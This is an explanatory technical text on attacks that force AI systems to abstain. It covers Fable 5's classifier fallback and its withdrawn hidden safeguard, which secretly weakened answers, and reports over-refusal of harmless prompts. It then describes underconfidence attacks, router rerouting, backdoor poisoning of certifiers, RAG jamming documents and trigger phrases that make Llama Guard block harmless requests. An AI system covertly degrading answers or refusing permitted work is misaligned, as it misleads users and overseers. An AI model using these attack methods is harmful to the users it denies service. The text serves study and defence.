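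### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to another model

When a safeguard blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, another model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answered the requests that the classifiers detected.

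The fallback differs between products. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user, according to its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, app users can also turn off switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

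*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that show how much the second model recovers. Vals AI, an outside testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. The 37.62-point difference is the term $a\,u_{\text{fallback}}$ in the first formula. The safeguards must therefore have blocked between 38% and 44% of the questions, and Opus must have answered at least 85% of those correctly.

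An attacker who forced every request to fall back would reduce the service to the level of Opus 4.8. The loss would be small on one broad index of ten tests, where Fable 5 with its fallback scored only 3.5% higher than Opus alone. It would be larger on long tasks like those in Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without falling back, compared with 15.8% for Opus.

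At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified triggers, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. The blocks were also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, as reporting that Fable 5 switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which the only input was "hello!".

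Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, while still generally catching harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could help or harm. Most of the original biology fallbacks were therefore probably unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner.

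Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any previous launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

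Under Chow's rule, the system can abstain readily if the fallback model is nearly as good as the first, because users then lose little when it abstains. A professional biologist loses much more, because they need exactly the abilities that the fallback model lacks.

The fallback also limits what an attacker can achieve, though one trigger may affect more than one answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a block. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the text is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. In the first formula, $a$ would then rise for the whole conversation rather than for a single request.

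### Whether to tell the user

One of Fable 5's original safeguards had no fallback. It covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of the system card, which stated that Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The card explicitly ruled out switching to another model, although some press reports described a silent switch to a weaker one.

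Researchers objected to the hidden safeguard within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

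In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained that the company hid the safeguards because people can probe a visible one until they find a way round it. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives. Anthropic expected the visible version to flag more harmless requests until the company improved the classifiers.

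So telling users that a request was blocked reduces availability, but it is usually worthwhile. Users who know about the block can rephrase the request, appeal or use another service. If they unknowingly get a weakened answer instead, they may build on it, which can be worse than getting no answer. Secrecy would also hide an attack. If planted text triggered a hidden safeguard, neither the user nor anyone investigating the bad answers would have an obvious place to start.

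The notice also has to reach whoever relies on the answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded switches between models in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. An automated system that reads only the answers would have missed the switch.

### When the fallback fails too

If the reviewers are overwhelmed or the fallback model is down, the system can let the original output through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a system that fails closed: if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the programming interface returns the refusal without trying that model. Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback model's limits high enough for the number of refusals they expect. Otherwise,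 a surge of blocked requests, whether accidental or deliberately caused, leaves users with no answer instead of a weaker one.

A system that fails closed can block far more people than its check was meant to stop. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

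In the invented service, 200 forced abstentions a day leave 60 cases that nobody can review. If the service fails closed and the 60 are randomly selected from the queue, about 43 of them belong to honest users, who get no answer. If it fails open, it could release the model's answers to the 60 cases with the highest scores. The model gets one in six requests wrong when they score between 0.80 and 0.90, so this would add about ten errors a day to the usual 48.

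Chow's rule applies here if the cost of a review is replaced with the cost of leaving a request unanswered. An error costs as much as ten reviews, and one in six of these answers is wrong, so releasing an answer has an expected cost of about 1.7 reviews. The service should fail open if leaving the user without an answer costs more than that.

This calculation holds only if the errors are accidental. An attacker who knows that the service fails open can use a denial-of-service attack to fill the queue, so that a harmful output gets through without review. Failing open is therefore acceptable only where the operator can tolerate the worst output an attacker could get released. A shop might publish an unreviewed product description, which it can correct later, but hold an unreviewed payment until a person is free to check it.

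## Testing how easily a classifier can be made to abstain

The invented service's reviewers can handle 140 forced abstentions a day, so its designer needs to know how much effort an attacker would need to force that many. That depends on whether the attacker can alter inputs, tamper with the training data or run the system. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on image classifiers that are now several years old.

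### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.93 for "stop", 0.05 for "no entry" and 0.02 for all other signs together. An attacker can alter many pixels slightly, each in the direction that lowers the top score or raises the second. If the top two scores become 0.50 and 0.48, the classifier still labels the sign correctly, but a system with a threshold of 0.90 abstains. Smaller changes would also work, as long as they brought the top score below 0.90.

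If the threshold is above 0.5, an attacker never needs a larger change to force an abstention than to force a wrong label. To change the label, the attacker has to push the input past the point where the top two classes tie. At a tie the top score is at most 0.5, so a smaller change in the same direction would have made the system abstain. If an attacker can change a classifier's label on 40% of inputs, the same attacker can therefore make it abstain on at least 40%.

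*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE, the first general attack of this kind. ACE computes how each pixel affects the confidence score, then changes every pixel by the same small amount to lower the score for right answers or raise it for wrong ones. If the label changes, ACE tries again with a smaller amount. Under this attack, one network labeled a pair of binoculars as a tank with higher confidence than it gave a real tank. Under the strongest version, about 20% of that network's most confident answers were wrong. A user could raise the threshold and lose many right answers, or keep the same coverage and accept the errors.

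ACE needs the true label of each image to know which way to move the confidence score, which Galil and El-Yaniv call a weakness for large attacks. An attacker who only wants abstention doesn't need the labels, because lowering the confidence of every answer is enough. Training the network to abstain didn't prevent the attack. Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet learns to classify and abstain together, and has a separate output for deciding whether to answer. Galil and El-Yaniv did more damage by attacking its ordinary class scores than by attacking that output.

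Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied the attack in more detail. If $k$ is the label that the classifier gives the original input $x$, and $p_j(x')$ is the score for class $j$ on the altered input $x'$, the attacker minimises

$$p_k(x') - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(x'),$$

on the condition that $k$ remains the top label and that the change stays within a set size. They call this an underconfidence attack. In the version for an attacker who sees only the scores, a search program tries a random change, keeps it if the gap shrinks and the label survives, and repeats this until the gap is below 0.01 or the budget runs out. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the best direction for each step instead.

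They tested two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), on small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), photographs of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs. The attacker saw only the scores:

| Images | Model | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 92% | 47% | 74 |
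| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 88% | 40% | 119 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 94% | 61% | 334 |
| Caltech-101 | ViT | 83% | 54% | 326 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 98% | 59% | 198 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 92% | 50% | 170 |

Accuracy stayed between 88% and 97%, as the attack requires. The average score gives only an upper limit on coverage. If more than about two-thirds of the scores were 90% or higher, the average would exceed 61%, so at a threshold of 0.90 none of these classifiers would have answered more than about two-thirds of the images. Actual coverage was probably much lower.

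### Why confidence is easier to lower than to raise

Obadinma and colleagues also compared lowering a classifier's confidence with raising it. They took images on which its confidence was within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, and tried to move it 10 points up or down. Lowering it took fewer queries in all 12 combinations of model, image set and starting confidence. Starting from 90% on CIFAR-100, lowering ResNet-50's confidence took an average of 8.5 queries, and raising it took 36.5. For ViT, the averages were 20 and 884.

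The tests that started from 90% exaggerate the difference between raising and lowering confidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%. A network first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. On the raw scale, going from 90% up to 99% is about three times as far as going down to 80%. From 80%, going up 10 points is only 1.5 times as far as going down 10, but raising confidence took between 1.5 and 8.7 times as many queries as lowering it. The conversion therefore explains part of the difference, but usually not all of it.

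A later paper, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), found the same asymmetry in Bayesian classifiers, which average over many plausible versions of a network to measure uncertainty better. It was easier to make these classifiers unsure of familiar images than sure of unfamiliar ones. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extended the tests to language models that state their confidence in words. In most cases, the attacks widened the gap between GPT-4's stated confidence and its accuracy.

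An operator can make the search harder by hiding the scores from users, but an attacker can then prepare the inputs on another model. Obadinma and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to lower ViT's confidence and then gave them to ResNet-50. ResNet-50's average confidence fell from 92% to 78%, or to 73% when they used ViT's weights to build the attack. This is much weaker than a direct attack, but it requires no queries to the target. Averaging the two models' outputs didn't prevent the drop, and the pair's average confidence fell from 92% to 71%, or to 64% when the attack used ViT's weights.

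Software that looks for signs of tampering gave uneven protection. On CIFAR-100, the detector SpectralDefense was 98% accurate against a standard attack that changes labels, but only 66% accurate against the underconfidence attack, where guessing would be about 50% accurate. On traffic signs, it was 93% accurate against the underconfidence attack that used the model's weights. A designer would have to test a detector on their own data before relying on it.

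### Changing what an input is connected to

A bank might use a graph neural network to classify an account partly by the accounts it trades with. An attacker can influence such a network by adding or removing connections instead of altering pixels. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who connects to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The fraud score might fall from 99% to 60%, which is too low for the bank to act automatically, so a person has to review the account.

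They found that the objective of Obadinma and colleagues works poorly on graphs. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a connection is either there or not, and a single one can push the runner-up past the top class. The label then changes and the attack has to stop. Closing the gap between the top two classes also doesn't make the model as unsure as possible, because both might still have a score of 50%. Dang and colleagues instead minimise the distance between the scores and an even spread over all $C$ classes:

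$$\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \log (C\,p_k).$$

This is zero when every class has the score $1/C$. The search also avoids connections that are likely to change the label and follows several promising graphs at once instead of only the best one so far.

In 100 attempts, the new method always succeeded and lowered confidence by an average of 36 points. A standard graph attack with the older objective succeeded 76 times and lowered it by an average of 29 points. But adding and removing the target's connections at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 24 points, two-thirds of the best result, without any clever search. This matters because Dang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see inside the model, which a fraudster usually can't.

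These figures may overstate how much better the new objective is at forcing abstention. The older attack mostly failed on predictions whose confidence was already around 55%, and a system with a threshold of 0.90 would have abstained on those anyway.

Dang and colleagues also show that the largest average gap an attacker could create between a model's confidence and its accuracy grows with the model's accuracy. If an ideal attacker could reduce every score to $1/C$ without changing any label, the gap would equal the accuracy minus $1/C$. For a model that is right 95% of the time on ten classes, that is 85 percentage points. This doesn't imply that accurate models are easier to attack.

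### Sending cases to the wrong expert

In a design called learning to defer, a system chooses which of several models or people should handle each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the component that makes this choice in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. One attack sends a case to any model or person other than the best one, and another sends it to one the attacker chooses.

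They simulated three experts for CIFAR-100. Each was right 94% of the time on the categories assigned to it, and one of them had only a few such categories. Without an attack, the whole system was right on 72.8% of images. Sending cases to the wrong agents reduced this to 17.2%, and steering them to the weakest expert reduced it to 13.4%. Steering them to one of the stronger experts reduced it only to 54.4% or 45.4%, depending on the expert. Only the component that assigned the cases saw the altered images, so the experts' own answers didn't change and all of the loss came from bad assignments.

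Montreuil and colleagues point out that such an attack could also overload an expert, or earn money for one who is paid per case. Their tests measured answer quality, not the experts' workload, so a designer would have to measure workload separately. Suppose the invented service assigned cases to its four reviewers by speciality instead of keeping a common queue. Each reviewer would get about 125 cases a day and could decide 160. An attacker could fill one reviewer's day by redirecting 35 cases from the other reviewers. This wouldn't increase the total number of abstentions, so an operator who watched only the overall abstention rate would miss it.

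*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes a similar attack on routers, which send some queries to a cheap language model and others to a stronger, more expensive one. The researchers searched for a short string of text that would make the router choose the stronger model when placed in front of any query. Strings found using one router also worked on others. An attacker can search once and reuse the string on every query, so as they send more queries, the average effort per redirected query approaches that of sending an ordinary one.

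### Making a certifier's proofs fail

A system that answers only when a certifier's proof succeeds gives an attacker other ways to force abstention. Before a network converts its raw scores into probabilities, the certifier calculates how low the top class's score could fall and how high every other class's score could rise, for all changes up to the stated size. It does this layer by layer, carrying a lower and an upper bound through the network. If $\underline{o}_c$ is the lower bound for the predicted class $c$ and $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper bound for another class $i$, the proof succeeds when

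$$\overline{o}_i < \underline{o}_c \quad \text{for every } i \ne c.$$

Suppose a network reads a digit as a 7. If the raw score for "7" can't fall below 4.5 and no other score can rise above 3.8, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer. If those bounds are instead 3.6 and 4.4, the possible scores overlap and the system abstains. This can happen even if no permitted change would alter the answer, because the bounds combine the worst case for each score, and there may be no single change that produces both. The approximations in each layer widen the bounds further.

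An attacker can force abstention by making the bounds overlap. In the direct attack of Lorenz and colleagues, the attacker adds a training penalty for images with the trigger, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner. The penalty disappears once the upper bound for some other class reaches the lower bound for the right one. Most tests of the indirect attack used one poisoned image for every 100 clean ones.

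The table shows the share of predictions with a successful proof, which is also the coverage of a system that answers only when it has one. The attack is the indirect one. The proofs cover changes of up to 0.02 per pixel for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs:

| Images | Training method | Clean images, before poisoning | Clean images, after | Images with the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
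| Digits | Ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Digits | On altered images | 92.1% | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Digits | For tight bounds | 97.3% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 18.7% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs | On altered images | 40.1% | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| Traffic signs | For tight bounds | 73.4% | 73.5% | 32.2% |

The poisoning is easier to detect on traffic signs than on digits, because two of the training methods lose about 8 points on clean images. A victim would still need to compare the model with an unpoisoned one to notice the loss.

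Lorenz and colleagues' headline claim is that 1% poisoned data can reduce the share of successful proofs by up to 95 percentage points. In their detailed results, however, the 95-point drop comes from the direct attack, in a version that also trains the model to label marked images correctly. That model read 98.6% of the marked digits correctly, but the certifier couldn't prove any of its answers for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. With poisoned data alone, the largest drop was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%. Half as much poisoned data reduced the share to 8.9%.

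The attack can also compromise integrity, causing the system to give wrong answers instead of abstaining. When the victim trained for tight bounds and asked for proofs covering changes of up to 0.05, the proofs still succeeded on 93.6% of the marked digits, so the system would have answered nearly all of them. But models trained this way labelled only about 9% of marked digits correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. The proofs don't catch these errors because they guarantee only that small changes won't alter the answer.

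Existing defences against backdoors helped little, because they look for a trigger that makes the model choose a particular label. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a small pattern that pushes every image towards one label, but there is no such label if the poisoned images are labelled at random. Neither it nor another detector found anything. Removing the 75% of neurons in one layer that were least active on clean images raised the share of successful proofs on marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on clean digits.

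These results come from small networks. When Lorenz and colleagues trained a larger one on traffic signs, the certifier couldn't prove any of its answers for changes of up to 0.01, even without poisoning. For changes of up to 0.003, it could prove 50% of the answers on clean data and 32% on marked data. Even at that smaller size, a system built on the network would have abstained on half its inputs before any attack, so these certifiers weren't ready for large models.

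Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. The invented service would then need 63 reviewers instead of four to review all 10,000 requests a day. They also call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain, which would let a designer plan for fewer reviewers.

### An operator who makes the model unsure on purpose

In the Mirage attack, a lender lowers its own model's confidence on the applicants it wants to turn away. Rabanser and colleagues prove that this is always possible for the usual kinds of neural network. The lender can add neurons that detect applicants in the chosen group and change only their scores, so everyone else gets exactly the same result as before.

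Building such neurons by hand is laborious, so in practice the operator retrains the model. Outside the chosen group, the training is ordinary. Inside it, with $C$ labels and a tilt of $\varepsilon$ towards the correct one, that label's target score is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}.$$

A model that predicts whether a borrower will repay has two labels, so a tilt of 0.2 gives targets of 60% and 40%. A smaller tilt lowers the model's confidence, which lets the operator separate the group more clearly but also makes the manipulation easier to detect.

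Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack on four tasks. The gap in the table is the difference between confidence and accuracy among predictions with about the confidence that the attack aims for:

| Task | Group targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 91.7% | 91.8% | 11 points |
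| High or low income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0% | 84.9% | 9 points |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9% | 57.0% | 33 points |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 84.0% | 83.9% | 58 points |

A calibration audit could reveal these gaps, but the lender might give the auditor false confidence scores, and it won't want to hand over the model. Rabanser and colleagues propose a defence called Confidential Guardian. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

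The lender first commits to a model so that it can't swap in another one during the audit. The auditor supplies reference data, such as past applicants whose outcomes are known. For each applicant, the lender proves that the confidence score came from the committed model. The protocol then sorts the applicants into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a limit made public at the start.

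A pass therefore proves that the committed model's calibration error is within the limit in every bin on the reference data. It doesn't prove that the lender treats everyone fairly. The lender could use a different model for real applicants, unless it also has to prove which model produced their scores. It could also send people to a burdensome review under a rule unrelated to the model. A failure doesn't prove bad intent either, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the model was well calibrated to begin with, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

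The reference data also has to include enough of the targeted people. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them, the attack became much harder to detect. Even with good data, other people in the same confidence bin can hide the gap between the model's accuracy and its confidence. The loan model was right about 94% of the time on the targeted applicants, but the attack aimed to lower its confidence on them to 60%, a gap of about 34 points. The measured gap was only 11 points, probably because the same bin also held applicants about whom the model was rightly unsure. With a limit of 15 points, the lender would probably have passed the audit. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group should therefore also check the model's calibration on that group alone.

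The average gap over all bins is a weaker test. The attack raised it from 0.9 to 2.9 points for the loan model, but it was already 6.6 points for the object classifier before any attack. Any limit low enough to flag the attacked loan model would also flag the unattacked object classifier.

The computing time and data transfer required limit how widely auditors can use the method. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan applicant, so an audit with 1,000 applicants would take seven minutes. For the model that guesses ages from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

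### Measuring coverage under attack

A tester can summarise attacks through the input in two numbers. One is coverage under attack, the share of inputs that the system still answers after someone has tried to make it abstain. If $s$ is the confidence score, $t$ the threshold and $N$ the number of inputs, then

$$\text{coverage under attack} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ with } s(x') \ge t \text{ for } x \text{ and every change } x' \text{ tried}}{N}.$$

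The tester has to state the largest change allowed and the number of attempts per input. The result is an upper limit on the classifier's resistance to forced abstention, because a better search might find changes this one missed. The other number, the cost per forced abstention, is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of forced abstentions.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compare ways of training image classifiers by measuring coverage and selective risk under attack. They find that several methods make a classifier's label harder to change but also make its uncertainty a worse guide to its errors. A classifier can therefore score well on the usual robustness tests and be a poor choice for a system that abstains.

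Their benchmark relies on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that search for inputs the classifier mislabels. Searching for inputs that lower its confidence would probably force more abstentions, so the tester should attack the score that the system compares with its threshold. The tester can also drop the requirement that the label stay correct. Obadinma and colleagues needed it to hide the attack from anyone checking accuracy, but a system that abstains withholds the label anyway.

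Suppose a tester takes 1,000 ordinary requests to the invented service, which answers 950 of them at a threshold of 0.90. The tester tries up to 100 changes on each of the 950 and forces 380 abstentions, after an average of 25 attempts each. The service still answers the other 570 after all 100 changes. Coverage is 95% on ordinary requests and 57% under attack. The tester has made 66,500 attempts, or 175 per forced abstention. At that rate, an attacker would need 24,500 queries a day to fill the 140 free places in the queue, more than twice the service's normal traffic.

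A real attacker might need far fewer queries by concentrating on the easiest requests, so the tester should also report how many queries the easiest tenth took. The published results vary widely. Forcing 140 abstentions would take about 1,200 queries, or 12% more traffic, if lowering the service's confidence were as easy as lowering ResNet-50's from 90% to 80% on CIFAR-100. It would take about 37,000 queries if the service were as hard to attack as ViT on Caltech-101, which took an average of 265 queries.

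The tester should compare these query counts with the number of unaltered requests it takes to cause an abstention. The service abstains on one ordinary request in 20, so anyone who can submit requests can add one case to the queue for every 20 they send. Such an attacker would gain from a search that takes 8.5 queries but not from one that takes 265. Attackers who tamper with a road sign or with someone else's data can't rely on ordinary requests in this way, because they don't choose the requests.

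The number of requests an attacker must send also depends on which model they use to search for inputs. Someone who prepares the inputs on another model sends the service only the finished ones, and if they all worked, 140 requests a day would be enough. The tester should therefore report the number of requests both for an attacker who can see the scores and for one who has to work on a substitute model.

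Altering inputs won't reveal a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. The tester can instead plant one by adding marked images with random labels to a copy of the training data and retraining the model, then measure coverage on marked inputs. This shows how much damage poisoning 1% of the data would do, but not whether someone has already poisoned it.

The tester should repeat the attack at every threshold the designer is considering. The effort needed to fill the queue is the number of free places times the effort needed to force one abstention. A lower threshold will probably leave more places free and make each abstention harder to force.

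## Testing how easily a language model system can be made to refuse

To make an image classifier abstain, an attacker has to lower its confidence score. A language model system usually abstains in words, after reading text from several sources, and outsiders can often write some of that text. An attacker can therefore try to make the system refuse other people's requests by planting a document, a web page or a line in a template for it to read.

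### Jamming a question with one document

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model together with the question. An embedding model converts each document $d$ into a list of numbers $E(d)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question $q$, the system computes the similarity

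$$\text{sim}\bigl(E(q), E(d)\bigr)$$

for every document. It passes the $k$ documents with the highest values to the language model, which uses them to write an answer.

The documents may be web pages, customer reviews or a company's internal records, and an attacker can often add one. In a jamming attack, the added document stops the system from answering a chosen question. A restaurant owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, point out that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because it contains no claim to check and language models often refuse anyway.

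The attacker can ask the system questions and can add and edit one document, but can't change anyone else's. The attacker knows the exact wording of the targeted question, but not which models the system uses or how many documents it retrieves. The planted document repeats that question, which puts it among the five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time. An automatic search produces the rest of the text. In each round, it tries 32 small changes, asks the system the question after each one, and keeps the change that brings the answer closest in meaning to a refusal.

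The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries per question, while the attacks on image classifiers took at most a few hundred per image. But a planted document affects everyone who asks the question until someone removes it, whereas an altered image forces one abstention.

Shafran and colleagues tried the attack on six small open models, with 100 questions from each of two collections, one of Wikipedia pages and one of other web pages. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. When they asked Llama-2-7B how many seasons of the series *Goliath* there are on Amazon, for instance, it replied that the documents didn't give the number. The middle column below covers both collections, two embedding models and three kinds of refusal. The right-hand column covers only the Wikipedia questions and one embedding model:

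| Model | Questions jammed by documents made for this model | Questions jammed by documents made for another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% | 1–16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% | 0–9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% | 13–19% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% | 0–8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% | 2–12% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% | 0–8% |

The same documents jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers poorly because the attacker controls only one of the five documents the model reads. When they ran the search directly against three commercial models, it jammed between one and three out of ten questions, but ten questions are too few to give a precise rate.

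Models with better safety scores were also easier to jam in a comparison of three similar models. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of toxicity, privacy and similar properties, and was the easiest to jam. This is plausible, because one way to jam a question is to make the answer look unsafe. But three models are very few, and the rankings on several other safety benchmarks didn't match the models' resistance to jamming at all. Llama-2-7B was also nearly as easy to jam by making information seem to be missing as by making the answer look unsafe. A designer can't infer resistance to jamming from a high or low safety score, and has to measure it.

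Suppose the example service answers questions from a shared collection of documents, and 150 users a day click a button that sends the same question. A single document that makes the system abstain on that question would send all 150 requests to the reviewers, who can handle only 140. Limiting requests per user wouldn't help, because the requests come from honest users. The attack would be much weaker if the users typed the question in their own words. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the document jammed only 2% to 16% of them, which would be 3 to 24 requests a day here.

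### What stops jamming, and at what price

Rewording every question automatically is therefore a possible defence. Shafran and colleagues tested several others, two of which retrain the language model:

| Defence | Questions jammed without it | Questions jammed with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword each question | 32–72% | 2–16% | 5–14% of questions lose their answer, though 6–10% gain one |
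| Retrieve ten documents instead of five | 66% and 39% on two models | 51% and 26% | Longer inputs, which may not fit |
| StruQ, which trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | 25–60% | 25–80% | Retraining |
| SecAlign, which also trains it away from the replies that such instructions ask for | 25–60% | 5–20% | Retraining, and the model may ignore proper instructions too |

StruQ reduced the success of attacks that simply tell the model to refuse. But it made the search-based attack more successful in eight of nine comparisons, probably because the documents used in that attack contain no instruction for the model to ignore. The tests of StruQ and SecAlign used only 20 questions, so small differences between the two defenses mean little.

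The defence that required the least computation was a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Ordinary documents averaged 16 and the planted ones 291, because the search produces text that reads like gibberish. Two newer attacks get round this filter by using fluent text.

### Newer models and fluent documents

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested jamming on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The search-based attack made Llama-3-8B refuse 63.7% of the Wikipedia questions but GPT-5.2 only 21.5%. A filter that screened the documents for prompt injection cut those rates to 5.8% and 5.0%. An operator with a recent model and an ordinary filter would have little to worry about from this attack alone, but there are other ways to jam a system.

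Their own attack, TabooRAG, does better. It uses a language model to write a fluent document that links the subject of the question to an invented legal or safety restriction. The document contains no command for a filter to find. Developers train their models to refuse similar kinds of request, so a document that makes one model refuse will often work on another. The attacker can therefore develop the document on a private imitation of a retrieval system, without ever querying the target.

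With the filter on, TabooRAG succeeded more often than every older attack on all nine models. Its success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the best older attack in each setting. One older attack, designed to plant false answers, still jammed 28.7% of the Wikipedia questions on GPT-5.2 after filtering, so TabooRAG's rate there must be higher.

This changes the estimate of an attacker's effort more than it changes the success rate. An operator might notice someone who asks the same question 5,000 times while editing a document. TabooRAG sends the target no queries, so the operator can catch it only when documents enter the collection.

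A system can also fail to answer without refusing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that make a model discuss the subject at length without committing to an answer. A user who asks about the origin of "Hotel California" might get several sentences about the song and a remark that accounts differ. Another language model scores each reply for how well it resolves the question, how specific it is and how much new information it contains, and the attack rewrites the documents until the score is low.

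The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time on 100 questions from each of three collections, one of them about personal finance. The system openly refused in under 15% of cases. Most of the tests used small models from 2023, although the attack documents also worked on some commercial models. The documents passed perplexity filters and still worked when the question was reworded.

In the invented service, the software would count a vague reply of this kind as an answer rather than a refusal, so it wouldn't reach a reviewer and the queue would stay short. The user would still go without the information, and would probably assume that the collection didn't contain it. An operator who watches coverage, selective risk and the queue might see nothing wrong, because a reply that contains no claim is hard to mark as an error.

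### Making a safeguard block harmless requests

An attacker can make a safeguard classify a harmless request as dangerous instead of making the model doubtful. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes such an attack on Llama Guard, a series of public classifiers from Meta that rate conversations as safe or unsafe. The attack program starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces and deletes pieces of it, keeping versions that are shorter and less obviously harmful but still trigger the safeguard. The result is a short, nearly meaningless phrase that causes a false positive when attached to almost any request.

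Adding a phrase of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Phrases of about 40 characters blocked 98.8% of requests when placed at the end, compared with 83.5% for phrases of similar length at a random position. Longer requests were harder to block, presumably because the phrase was a smaller part of the text.

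To do this, the attacker needs access to the safeguard's weights and to the victim's prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to each user's request. Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, but those of most commercial safeguards aren't public. The attacker might change the template through a security flaw in the application, or publish a useful-looking template and hope that people adopt it. Someone who can alter files on the victim's computer could also shut the application down directly, but using the phrase makes the failure appear to come from the service.

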